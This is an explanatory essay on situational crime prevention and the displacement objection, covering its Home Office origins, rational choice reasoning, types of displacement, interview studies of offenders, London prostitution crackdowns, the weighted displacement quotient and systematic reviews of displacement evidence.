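# Situational Crime Prevention and the Displacement Objection

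## What is situational crime prevention, and what is the displacement objection?

Situational crime prevention is a way of reducing specific crimes by changing the immediate setting so that they take more effort, carry more risk or bring less reward. Suppose many householders in an affluent suburb fit burglar alarms after newspapers report a run of break-ins. A burglar who still wants money might learn to silence alarms, look for houses without them, take up another kind of crime, or give up. *Crime As Opportunity*, a 1976 report by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used this example, and people have asked ever since what offenders do when a crime becomes harder to commit.

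Criminologists say crime is displaced when a preventive measure shifts it to a different place, time, target, method, crime type or offender. The displacement objection is the claim that blocking opportunities mostly moves crime in these ways and prevents little of it. If the claim is right, money spent on locks and cameras protects some people mostly by shifting crime onto others.

### Origins at the Home Office

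Ronald Clarke (1941–2025), later a professor at Rutgers University, developed situational crime prevention in the 1970s with colleagues in the Home Office Research Unit. The Unit had spent years studying whether correctional treatment reformed offenders, with discouraging results. During that work, as Clarke recalls in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), its researchers noticed that whether a boy ran away or re-offended while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the staff ran the place than on his personality or background. At one approved school, a residential school for young offenders, nearly three times as many boys absconded in November as in June, which Clarke and a co-author attributed to the long dark nights.

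The researchers reasoned that if a change of regime could prevent absconding, changes to streets, shops and cars might prevent ordinary crime. They found support in older work by Hartshorne and May, who in 1928 had given some 11,000 children the chance to cheat, steal and lie at home, at parties and in athletic contests. Children who were dishonest in one setting were not necessarily dishonest in another that differed only slightly, and very few were honest throughout. The 1976 report applied this reasoning to car theft and vandalism on buses. A journal reviewer replied that the idea of reducing opportunities would "never catch on", according to the editor's note to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994).

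Two Americans had related ideas slightly earlier. The architect Oscar Newman argued that the design of public housing could help residents watch over shared areas and keep strangers out, and C. Ray Jeffery coined the phrase "crime prevention through environmental design". Their followers have worked mostly on buildings and town planning. Situational prevention is broader, as the College of Policing notes in *What is situational crime prevention?*, and includes any measure that makes offending harder or riskier, such as a new refund rule in a shop.

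### Events instead of dispositions

Clarke thought criminologists had made two mistakes. They confused explaining crime with explaining the criminal, so they had theories of why certain people become delinquent but few of why a particular theft happens on a particular evening. They also confused controlling crime with dealing with the criminal, as though the only ways to reduce crime were to reform offenders, lock them up or frighten them.

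Situational measures are meant to prevent a crime before it happens, whereas punishment comes afterwards. The threat of punishment may also deter people beforehand, but the police must still detect an offence and a court must still impose the penalty. A situational measure may well raise the chance of capture, but it isn't designed to change the sentence. *Step 40*, part of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guidance for American police, explains that offenders can do little to avoid punishment once caught but a great deal to avoid being caught. Much of the work therefore falls to people outside the criminal justice system, such as shop managers, bus companies and hospital administrators. Clarke describes the approach as the scientific arm of the precautions everyone takes, like locking the front door.

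Under his definition, the measures must address a highly specific form of crime, alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. Even "burglary" is too broad to count as highly specific. In one British city, Poyner and Webb found that burglars after cash and jewellery mostly worked on foot in older houses near the centre, while those after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. They favoured better security at the point of entry in the inner city, and parking places and roadways that were more open to view in the suburbs.

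Much of the reasoning behind situational crime prevention comes from routine activity theory. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979 that a predatory crime, one in which an offender directly attacks a person or takes property, requires a likely offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian present. A guardian can be anyone whose presence hinders the crime, including a neighbour or a police officer. Cohen and Felson used the theory to explain the growth of residential burglary in the United States between 1960 and 1970. More people lived alone and more women went out to work, so more homes stood empty by day, and televisions had become light enough to carry off. This explanation doesn't require an increase in the number of people inclined to steal. The theory also implies that fewer targets or more guardians should reduce crime,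 even if every offender remains as willing as before.

Clarke's catalogue of practical techniques grew from twelve in 1992 to sixteen in 1997, and in 2003 he and Derek Cornish expanded it to twenty-five. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sets them out in five families of five:

- **Increase the effort.** Manufacturers fit steering column locks, so that a thief who gets into a car cannot easily drive it away.
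- **Increase the risks.** A convenience store puts two clerks on duty where it used to have one.
- **Reduce the rewards.** A clothes shop attaches tags that spill ink on the garment if a thief tampers with them.
- **Reduce provocations.** A stadium seats rival football supporters in separate enclosures.
- **Remove excuses.** A roadside board shows drivers their own speed.

The word "opportunity" doesn't quite fit the provocation and excuse families. They belong because Clarke counts moral judgement among the things an offender weighs. For example, many people who would take stationery from an employer would never rob a pensioner.

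### The objection at full strength

In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) answers the objection that physical measures only suppress an impulse to offend, which will show itself on another occasion and "perhaps in even more harmful form".

The displacement objection assumes that the causes of crime lie in the offender, in addiction, poverty, upbringing or temperament, none of which a better lock changes. A modern city also contains more targets than anyone could protect, and there is some evidence that many offenders are versatile and mobile. It then seems to follow that motivation determines how many crimes take place, while the setting determines only where and when. Critics and defenders alike call this the "hydraulic" view because it treats motivation like water under constant pressure, so that closing one outlet forces the same quantity out of another. Europeans sometimes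 compare it to a waterbed. On this view, policy should reduce motivation rather than protect targets, through jobs for unemployed young people, the revival of run-down communities, and sport.

Barnes (1995), in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, separates the claim that displacement is inevitable from the claim that it is always bad. The two are usually made together, but someone can accept either and deny the other. Barnes also found almost nobody in some fifteen years of published literature who seriously argued the objection. Supporters of situational prevention were stating it themselves in order to refute it, while academic critics complained instead that governments were neglecting the social causes of crime. The objection has been more common outside the journals. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, still ranked it among the most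 common criticisms that officers meet.

The hydraulic view persists partly because observation can hardly refute it. Ken Pease, a British criminologist, imagined a measure after which some burglars turn to robbery near home, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing. Even if they all kept offending, the extra crimes would be lost in the normal fluctuations of the statistics. Defenders of situational prevention therefore cannot prove that no crime was displaced. But objectors cannot use the same data to show that it was, because burglary would fall with no visible rise elsewhere whether displacement was total and scattered or the burglars had stopped. The hydraulic view needs some support besides the fact that nobody can rule it out.

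Mayhew and colleagues had already rejected the premise about motivation in their 1976 report, doubting that there was any "floating body of people with anti-social tendencies" bound to commit crime of one sort or another. They expected the suburban burglar to try unprotected houses or learn to disable alarms, which they called "specific" displacement. They thought "general" displacement, to a markedly different crime, much less likely. Raiding a bank takes a team and carries far greater risks, and robbing people in the street means facing the victim, which housebreakers were traditionally thought to avoid. The founders of the approach therefore accepted that some crime would move, but disputed the assumption that all of it must.

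### Six ways for crime to move

Thomas Reppetto distinguished five types of displacement in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Mythbuster* illustrates the original five with a single pickpocket. The drug dealer in the last row illustrates the sixth.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | The pickpocket waits for a police patrol to finish. |
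| Spatial | The place | The pickpocket leaves a well-policed railway station for a busy bus station. |
| Target | The victim or object | Universities put their students on guard, and the pickpocket turns to elderly people. |
| Tactical | The method | The pickpocket stops lifting wallets unnoticed and starts staging distractions. |
| Crime type | The offence | The pickpocket takes up shoplifting. |
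| Offender | The person | Police arrest a drug dealer, and a rival takes over the customers. |

Guerette would remove the last row, because he reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make in order to keep offending, and calls the arrival of a new dealer "replacement". The disagreement is partly about terminology. But in this case the authorities have removed a person and left the opportunity in place, so the problem applies to arrest and imprisonment at least as much as to locks and alarms.

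Offenders can also combine these types of displacement. In response to one measure, a burglar may move to another neighbourhood, work at a different hour and use new tools. Hesseling, in *Displacement*, was surprised that so few researchers allowed for this.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as displacement. Alarms and better safes have nearly ended the burglary of banks. Barnes asks about a young offender who robs convenience stores and has never considered burgling a bank, because nobody he knows has done it. Clarke and Pat Mayhew denied that this was displacement, because nobody had blocked this particular person. Barnes thinks it could fairly be called "generational" displacement. Definitions also differ in their time limits. Bennett and Wright, who interviewed burglars, counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. Under the broadest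 definition, any thwarted offender who ever commits another crime is displaced. Barnes concludes that displacement can look impossible, inevitable or anything in between, depending on the definition. He is surely right that a percentage means little unless one knows which definition was used.

### When movement does less harm, or more

Barr and Pease also questioned the assumption that displacement is always a failure. They called it benign when the new crime does less harm than the crime it replaced, and malign when it does more. Displacement is benign, for example, when a robber turns to petty theft. Guerette adds the example of a drug market that moves from a residential street to a remote area. He also points out that if a neighbourhood has a hundred fewer crimes and a nearby area has fifty more, the measure has still prevented fifty. Barr and Pease went further and counted a shift of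 crime from a heavily victimised area to a quiet one as benign because it shares the burden more equally, though residents of the quiet area might disagree.

Clarke cites the New York subway as a case of malign displacement. After the transit authorities bullet-proofed the booths where clerks sold tokens, some attackers set fire to the booths with gasoline. The new method was worse than the old one, and a count of attacks alone would not have shown this.

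Crime can also fall beyond the places, times or targets that a measure covered. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) gave this effect its standard name, diffusion of benefits. Earlier researchers had repeatedly found it and called it a "halo", a "free rider" effect or a "bonus", without seeing that they were describing the same thing. The clearest example is a fleet of eighty double-deck buses in the north of England. The operator put live cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet. Children had heard that the cameras could get them into trouble, and they could not tell which buses had them.

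Clarke and Weisburd call that process deterrence, because the offender overestimates the risk of being caught. They distinguish it from discouragement, in which the offender decides that the crime is no longer worth the effort. On one British housing estate, burglars had been breaking in to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. After the estate replaced the meters in homes that had already been burgled, burglars could no longer count on finding one, and the risk of burglary fell in the other homes too. The hydraulic picture leaves out both processes, because it assumes that crime prevented in one place must reappear elsewhere.

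### Beyond burglary

One of the twenty-five techniques is controlling tools and weapons, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of refusing to sell spray paint to juveniles. The same reasoning lies behind controls on nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and the ingredients of explosives, and behind proposals to restrict computing power, the specialised chips on which developers train advanced artificial intelligence. These are all forms of access denial, which means keeping a material, tool or capability away from people who might misuse it. Critics can object, as they did to burglar alarms, that a determined person will find another supplier or another method. A town that prevents a hundred burglaries but causes fifty elsewhere has still reduced the total, but a similar reduction is much less reassuring when a single displaced attack could start an epidemic.

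## Why would a blocked offender give up instead of switching?

Supporters of situational prevention use the rational choice perspective to explain what a blocked offender does next. On this view, offenders want something, such as money, excitement or status, and weigh the effort and risk of getting it against the reward. They may decide hastily and with poor information. A burglar rarely knows what a house contains, and may go by habit or by how the last burglary went. But if offenders respond at all to what they perceive, a harder or riskier crime should attract fewer of them.

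Nick Tilley, a British criminologist, asks whether crime would rise if all existing security disappeared. Almost anyone would say yes. If so, the amount of crime depends on more than the number of people inclined to commit it, and adding security should be able to reduce the total, though the thought experiment doesn't show by how much.

### When is one crime a substitute for another?

In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features of a crime that matter to someone deciding whether to commit it. These are the skills, risks, drawbacks and rewards as that person sees them. For thefts of cash, they include the likely haul, the need for equipment or accomplices, and whether the thief has to face the victim. Two crimes are substitutes for a person only if they are alike in the properties that person cares about.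 A housebreaker who dreads confrontation may therefore find shoplifting a closer substitute than street robbery, even though robbery might bring more money.

People who commit the same crime can have quite different substitutes for it. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, discuss a device that stops a thief from starting a car without its key. Professionals who steal cars to sell mostly want recent models, so they run out of easy targets within a few years once every new car has an immobiliser. Joyriders, who are less particular, can go on taking old cars until the last unprotected ones are scrapped, which takes about 25 years.

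Clarke and Weisburd use similar reasoning to explain why car and bicycle thefts did not rise much in Germany when helmet laws made it harder to ride off on a stolen motorcycle. A bicycle is less exciting and less useful for getting around than a motorcycle, and a car may be harder to steal.

### A simple model

A route to a crime has some chance of success, some benefit if it succeeds, and some cost in effort and risk. Its value to the offender is

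value = chance of success × benefit − cost.

A blocked offender switches only if the best remaining way to offend is worth more to them than not offending. Not offending includes whatever they would do instead, such as earning the money, borrowing it or having a quiet evening.

Suppose a casual offender values success at 100, a committed offender values it at 300, and they are otherwise alike.

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Value to the casual offender | Value to the committed offender |
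|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | 0.8 | 20 | 60 | 220 |
| Alternative route | 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 105 |
| Not offending | – | – | 10 | 10 |

Both offenders use the main route while it is open. If someone blocks it, the casual offender quits, because the alternative is worth 5 and not offending is worth 10. The committed offender switches, because they value the alternative at 105.

With these numbers, the main route is worth taking for anyone who values success at more than 37.5, and the alternative is worth taking for anyone who values it at more than 110. Blocking the main route therefore stops everyone between those two figures and displaces everyone above 110. How much crime moves depends on how many offenders fall in each range, so there is no reason to expect the same displacement rate for every crime.

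The quality of the alternative matters as much as commitment. If the alternative succeeded seven times in ten and cost only 30, the casual offender would value it at 40 and would switch as well. The value of not offending matters too. If it rose to 110, perhaps because of a decent job, the committed offender would still prefer the main route, worth 220. But if the main route were also blocked, even this offender would quit, because the alternative is worth only 105. Neither the job nor the obstacle would have prevented the crime by itself. Critics who want governments to spend on jobs instead of locks may be choosing between two policies that complement each other.

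Gabor (1990), in *Crime Displacement and Situational Prevention*, observes that both sides of the debate think offenders are adaptable. Critics expect a blocked offender to find another crime, while supporters expect the same person to find a lawful way of meeting the same need. Gabor thought the evidence was ambiguous but suggested partial displacement. The model allows either outcome, depending on the offender's next-best option.

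### Familiarity and the cost of learning

Switching is harder when an offender has to learn how to commit an unfamiliar crime. Offenders mostly notice opportunities in places they know, such as the streets around their home and workplace and the routes between them. Eck (1993), in *The threat of crime displacement*, proposed that offenders are less likely to take an opportunity the further it is from these places, which he called "familiarity decay". The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing applies the idea to targets and tactics as well as places. If offenders do switch, they should mostly choose nearby places, similar targets and similar methods.

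Waiting requires even less learning. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders are more likely to try to outwait a measure than to go somewhere very different, which would explain why the effects of police crackdowns tend to fade. Offenders can't outwait a permanent change, such as a redesigned building.

In a set of lecture slides, Eck argues that the hydraulic view also cannot explain why offenders do not move before anyone blocks them. If another place or method were just as good, some offenders should already have been using it. Presumably the blocked option was the best one they knew, so switching usually leaves them with something worse. After London post offices installed screens between clerks and customers, some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns through the screen, but Hesseling reports that these robberies were more likely to fail. However, a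 method that is worse for the offender can also be worse for the victim, as the arson attacks on New York's subway booths showed.

Learning also makes displacement depend on how far ahead an offender looks. Suppose that 30 of the alternative's cost of 45 comes from learning it, which the offender does only once. For a single crime, the casual offender still quits. But two crimes by the alternative route are worth 35 each, or 40 in total after subtracting the 30 for learning, while staying out of crime both times is worth 20. Anyone who expects to offend at least twice should therefore switch.

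When immobilisers were introduced, thieves at first had to steal the key or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. Van Ours and Vollaard report that thieves took about ten years to find a way to reprogram a car's electronics, and the technique still requires preparation and technical knowledge that occasional thieves seldom have. A study that follows offenders for only a year or two could therefore miss displacement among the most skilled.

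### What burglars and addicts told interviewers

Bennett and Wright (1984), in *Constraints to Burglary*, interviewed 128 people serving custodial sentences in southern England for residential burglary. Nearly half said they had always been able to complete their burglaries. Of the others, 43% said they had then committed the crime elsewhere, 41% had given up temporarily or for good, and 16% said it depended on the circumstances. The much-quoted 43% represents only about thirty people. Some of those who gave up took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

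Most of the burglars had not expected the police to catch them, and some were used to prison and did not much mind it. But when the researchers asked which houses they would choose, sometimes using photographs or videotapes, the burglars cared most about whether anyone was home and whether other people could see them at work. These features of the setting mattered more to them than the punishment, as the rational choice account would predict.

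Dutch burglars were more persistent. In a study that Hesseling reviews, 72% of those who had failed to break into a house said they then chose another target. When the interviewers asked what they would do if they could not complete a burglary, only 4% said they would stop offending altogether.

Even drug addicts, who might seem the hardest people to discourage because they need money every day, sometimes give up when a crime is blocked. Interviews with 89 addicts in Amsterdam showed that both their drug use and their inclination to steal varied over time. In the United States, Cromwell and colleagues interviewed thirty active burglars who were addicts. When a neighbour, dog or alarm put them off, they sometimes burgled another house, but just as often they borrowed money, shoplifted or sold something they owned. Shoplifting is still displacement to another type of crime, though a fairly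 benign one.

A third group of interviewers, in the Dutch city of Groningen, sorted 62 addicts by their way of life and judged that about half were inclined to displace their crimes. Those with the longest criminal records were likely to become more aggressive when blocked. If that is right, the offenders most committed to crime may be both the least likely to give up and the most dangerous when they switch.

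These interviews are good evidence that some determined offenders give up when blocked, but they can't be used to estimate what proportion of crime moves. Barnes points out that the samples were small, that many participants were prisoners who had volunteered, and that what someone says about an imaginary burglary may differ from what they would do in a real one. The method also favours older and more experienced offenders. People who gave up after one failure seldom end up in a study of imprisoned burglars, so the interviews probably overstate displacement among offenders in general. They could also understate it, because Bennett and Wright counted only replacement crimes on the same day and would have missed a burglar who tried again another day. Gabor criticised the one-day limit for this reason.

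### Two London crackdowns

In the 1980s, residents, police and local councils tried to drive street prostitution out of two London neighbourhoods by closing roads to passing drivers and policing the streets more heavily. *Kerb-Crawling, Prostitution and Multi-Agency Policing* (Matthews, 1993) looked at what happened to the women who had worked there.

Over 200 women had worked as prostitutes in Finsbury Park, north London, with varying degrees of commitment. Matthews had the police computer searched for 253 women whom officers had arrested there in 1985. By 1991, 65 were still involved in prostitution in north London and 50 had later convictions in other areas. The police had no trace of further involvement for the remaining 138, or 55%. Matthews concludes that more than half had stopped rather than moved elsewhere.

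That probably overstates the crackdown's effect. Some women may have used names unknown to the police, as Matthews acknowledges, and others may have gone on working indoors. He also suggests in the same study that many women spend five years or less in prostitution. Six years passed between the arrests and the search, so many would have left anyway, and he had no comparison group to show how many. The search also gives some reason to doubt that the least committed women simply gave up. Matthews had earlier said this of the "away-day" women, who came to London by train to work, but the search showed that about thirty of them had resumed after a period of disruption.

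Only 30 to 40 women worked on the streets of Streatham, in south London, and most of them saw prostitution as a career. Matthews's team briefly interviewed twelve of them as they left the police station. Those who discussed money said they earned about £100 a day, and most knew of no other work that would pay as well. After the council closed roads in December 1989, the number of women fell only slightly. Most of the trade moved to nearby streets and the main shopping road, and some women began working until three or four in the morning. Matthews considers this benign displacement, because the women caused less disturbance on a busy road than outside people's homes.

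Penalties may even have made it harder to stop. The average woman working as a prostitute in Streatham was arrested about thirty times in 1989 and paid about £750 in fines. An internal police report noted that prostitution was usually the only way she could pay them. In the model, the fines lowered the value of not offending, because a woman who stopped working still owed the money.

Their customers were easier to deter. Many seemed to fear publicity more than a fine, and very few of those the police cautioned appeared in the records again. The police dealt with 151 kerb-crawlers, men who drive around looking for women selling sex, between January and April 1988. In the same months they dealt with 68 in 1989 and 49 in 1990. Most of this decline came before the road closures, so the new layout cannot explain it.

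Commitment is a plausible reason why more of the trade survived in Streatham than in Finsbury Park, but there may be others. Matthews also faults the Streatham police for failing to coordinate their crackdown with the road closures, which gave the trade time to reorganise. Success in one city also doesn't guarantee success in another. In Vancouver, police extensively enforced a new law against communicating in public to buy or sell sex. Lowman (1992), in *Street Prostitution Control*, concluded that this punitive approach merely displaced the trade and created other problems.

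### Why offenders avoid targets that nobody protected

The values in the model are the offender's own estimates, and mistakes in them can produce diffusion of benefits. Suppose the casual offender cannot tell protected targets from unprotected ones, and an attempt on a protected target always fails. If only one target in sixteen is protected, the main route is still worth 55 and the offender carries on. But if the offender believes that two-thirds are protected, the route seems worth less than 7. Not offending is worth 10, so the offender quits and leaves the unprotected targets alone too.

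Clarke and Weisburd give a real example of such deterrence: Caller-ID, a device that shows the number of an incoming call. When the telephone company introduced it in parts of New Jersey, annoying calls fell by about 20%, although only 1 or 2% of customers had the device. Callers could not know which ones. Similarly, after a university library installed an electronic security system, thefts of cassettes fell as much as thefts of books, even though the system could not detect cassettes.

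Discouragement, their other mechanism, can work even if the risk of arrest stays the same. Some American drivers used to feed parking meters with slugs, worthless discs the size of a coin. When a city fitted some of its meters with a device that rejected slugs, drivers used fewer of them in the old meters as well. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that drivers could perhaps tell the meters apart but had stopped carrying slugs. The London post office screens were there to frustrate robbers and did nothing to catch them, yet robberies of staff and customers outside the screens also fell.

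A benefit that rests on offenders' false beliefs may not last. In 1965 New York put extra police on the subway between eight in the evening and four in the morning. Robberies dropped by day as well as by night, but Hesseling reports that the effect wore off after about eight months. Clarke and Weisburd accept that offenders may eventually realize the risk is lower than they thought. They describe the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's proposal to keep offenders uncertain by moving police crackdowns around at random. Removing coin meters from burgled homes on a housing estate gave more solid protection, because it actually reduced the chance of finding cash in any given house.

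### The critics' best case

Critics often say that the rational choice account cannot explain crimes of rage or excitement. Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, accepts that situational measures help against theft and other crimes for gain, but thinks they offer limited protection against a growing number of "expressive" crimes. This is a fair criticism of the measures' scope, but it gives less support to the displacement objection. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, people who offend to express a feeling are less likely to move elsewhere when the situation changes. For example, a man who would have started a fight in one pub doesn't usually look for a fight in another.

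Planned crimes by strongly motivated people are a more serious difficulty. Someone who wants a particular result, such as a certain person's death, may not care much how it comes about, so the properties that limit a thief's choices, such as a dislike of confrontation or a taste for excitement, rule out fewer methods. A planner also has time to look for alternatives and learn an unfamiliar technique. A thief who needs money can borrow it, but a planner may have no lawful substitute. Many terrorists seem to fit this description. The formula can accommodate such people if their benefit is set high enough, but it then predicts that they will switch, as the critics say. Someone can therefore accept the whole rational choice account and still hold the displacement objection for these offenders.

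This flexibility is also a weakness in the theory. Nobody can directly observe how much an offender values a crime. If researchers infer strong commitment from switching and weak commitment from quitting, no result could count against the theory. The hydraulic view has the same fault. To test the rational choice account properly, researchers would have to assess offenders' commitment and list their alternatives before a prevention measure began, predict who would switch, and then follow the offenders to see whether they did.

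Few studies have come close to testing why a blocked offender would give up instead of switching. Barnes notes that much of the early research was theoretical or treated displacement as a side issue. Bennett and Wright asked burglars to remember past failures, and Matthews compared two neighbourhoods that differed in policing as well as in offenders' commitment. Researchers in Jersey City later came closer by interviewing offenders about a crackdown in their own area.

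## How much ordinary crime moves when opportunities are blocked?

Researchers measure how much crime moves by counting crimes in several places before and after a preventive measure begins. In most evaluations of locks, alarms, lighting and similar measures, any increase in crime nearby was smaller than the decrease where the measure was used, and sometimes crime fell nearby too. The evidence on police patrols has been more mixed since a very large experiment in Bogotá, where thefts may have moved to neighbouring streets. Researchers know much less about whether crime moves over long distances, after long delays, or to other targets and methods.

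### Counting crimes in three areas

A standard evaluation compares three areas. The treated area gets the prevention measure. Researchers look for displaced crime in the catchment area, which surrounds the treated area and does not get the measure. The control area resembles the treated area but should be too far away for the measure to affect it, so crime there gives some idea of what would have happened without the measure.

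Suppose a town fits better locks to the homes in one district, and the police count burglaries for a year before and a year after.

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after |
|---|---|---|
| A (treated) | 200 | 120 |
| B (catchment) | 300 | 310 |
| C (control) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two British criminologists, Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, devised the weighted displacement quotient to compare the change in the catchment area with the change in the treated area:

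quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Each letter stands for the number of crimes in that area, with 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after. Dividing by the control area's count adjusts for town-wide trends. In this example, burglaries in the catchment area rose from 0.30 to 0.31 of the control area's count (+0.01), while burglaries in the treated area fell from 0.20 to 0.12 of it (−0.08). The quotient is therefore 0.01 / −0.08 = −0.125, meaning extra burglaries in the catchment area offset an eighth of the treated area's reduction.

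If crime fell in the treated area relative to the control area, a positive quotient suggests diffusion of benefits, and one between 0 and −1 suggests partial displacement. At −1, the extra crimes nearby cancel the whole gain, and below −1 the prevention measure appears to have left the town worse off.

The total net effect expresses the result as a number of crimes:

net effect = (A0 × C1/C0 − A1) + (B0 × C1/C0 − B1)

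Each bracket is the number of crimes expected if the area had followed the control area's trend, minus the number that occurred. Here the result is (200 − 120) + (300 − 310) = 70 burglaries prevented. Guerette treats any number above zero as a sign that the measure worked overall.

A different trend in the control area would change the answer, even if the counts in the treated and catchment areas stayed the same. If burglaries in the control area had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the town could have expected 180 in the treated area and 270 in the catchment area without the new locks. The locks would then have prevented 60 burglaries in the treated area, while the catchment area would have had 40 more than expected. The net gain would be 20, and the quotient would be −0.67.

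The measure can also affect the control area. If burglars avoid it because they think its homes have new locks too, burglary will seem to have been falling anyway, and the evaluators will underestimate the effect of the locks. If burglars move into it, the evaluators will overestimate the effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes one remedy, which is to draw two rings around the treated area and use only the outer one as the control. Lee and McCrie (2024), in *The Bounty of Buffers*, used nested zones of this kind to study burglar alarms. Alarms reduced burglary considerably, with no sign that it had moved elsewhere. This partly answers the question Mayhew and colleagues raised in 1976 about the suburb with new alarms, though the study didn't establish whether some burglars learned to silence them or took up other crimes.

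The quotient also doesn't show how much of a change could be due to chance, which is a problem when the numbers are small. If burglaries occur independently and at random, the counts for two years in an area with about 300 a year will typically differ by about 20 through chance alone, so the ten extra burglaries in the catchment area could easily be luck. When a colleague asked how to put confidence intervals around the quotient, Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, replied that it couldn't be done and devised a different statistic that allows them. The quotient is also unreliable when a measure has hardly worked, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

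### What the reviews found

The first reviews appeared in the early 1990s. Eck found substantial displacement in only 9% of 33 studies, and Hesseling found no sign of it in 40% of the studies he reviewed. Neither searched the literature systematically, and they mostly counted studies rather than estimating how much crime had moved.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many evaluators looked for displacement in more than one way, which gave 574 observations. The reviewers found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations and of diffusion in 27%. Thirteen studies had enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain in the treated area.

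The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing has published a breakdown by type that covers 572 of the observations:

| What might have changed | Observations | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

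Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place, although people often cite the overall figures to show that diffusion is as common as displacement. In the other four rows combined, 84 of 300 observations (28%) showed signs of displacement and 52 (17%) showed signs of diffusion. The familiar claim that crime doesn't simply move nearby therefore has better support than the claim that offenders don't change what they steal or how they steal it.

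These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. Chance alone would also produce some apparent cases of both, since crime in a catchment area rarely stays exactly level with crime in a control area.

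Guerette and Bowers left out studies of targeted police tactics. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 studies of patrols, crackdowns and other police work in particular places. Sixteen had enough data for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. On average, crime fell significantly in the treated areas. Changes in the catchment areas leaned towards diffusion but were not statistically significant.

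Studies of small areas might miss displacement, because offenders could travel further. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), by Telep and colleagues, therefore reviewed measures covering larger areas. It identified 43 studies and combined the results of 20. Crime again fell in the treated areas, and there was no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

The largest of these reviews concerns hot spots, small places such as street corners or single blocks where crime is concentrated. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) was written for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 65 studies available by February 2017, which contain 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller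 still in the 27 randomised studies. Where researchers had measured what happened nearby, diffusion was more likely than displacement.

Several of these reviews include some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 65 hot spots studies, 51 came from the United States. Still, the reviews' findings are hard to reconcile with total displacement unless most of the crime that disappeared went somewhere the researchers didn't look.

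### Why the percentages vary so much

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that had tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found at least some sign of it, whereas Guerette and Bowers had found signs in only 26% of their observations.

Most of this difference could come from whether a review counts studies or observations. A study that looks for displacement in several ways counts as positive if any one of them finds it. Suppose each observation has a 26% chance of showing displacement, independently of the others. A study with two observations then has a 45% chance of at least one positive result, and a study with three has a 59% chance. Guerette and Bowers had between five and six observations per study, which would raise the chance to about 80%. Observations within a study are not independent,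 so the true effect is probably smaller. The two reviews also covered different measures. Half of the 28 studies in which CREST found spatial displacement evaluated surveillance schemes, mostly police patrols.

CREST's figure for diffusion is higher still, at 30 of 33 studies, or 91%. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but the comparison is unfair. A count of crimes in a catchment area can show either, yet 69 studies reported looking for displacement and only 33 for diffusion. Some researchers may have discussed diffusion only after noticing that crime had fallen nearby. More studies in total found displacement than diffusion.

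The share of studies that found some displacement doesn't measure how much crime moved. A reviewer could count a measure as a case of displacement even if it prevented a hundred burglaries and caused only five elsewhere. CREST adds that researchers seldom compare the harm a measure prevents with the harm it causes.

### Jersey City: a study designed to find displacement

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues made displacement the main question of a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, and believed they were the first to do so (*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, 2010).

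The researchers chose one small area with a concentration of street prostitution and another with a concentration of drug dealing and violent crime. They wanted sites where offenders needed the money and would feel pressure to carry on. The surrounding areas had to have enough crime for a fall to show up, but not so much that a small rise would go unnoticed. The researchers drew two catchment areas around each site, one immediately next to it and one a little further out. They had to drop a third site, for burglary, because the police did not carry out the measures there consistently.

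At the prostitution site, two officers worked full time and the police ran seven operations in which policewomen posed as prostitutes to arrest customers. The city fenced off a particularly troublesome wooded area, and community groups offered the women social services and drug treatment. At the drug site, which previously had two officers, a nine-officer task force took over. Prosecutors pursued 21 repeat violent offenders through a fast-track programme intended to keep them in jail before trial, and inspectors used building codes to pressure landlords and shopkeepers. Officers carried maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest they made in the catchment areas.

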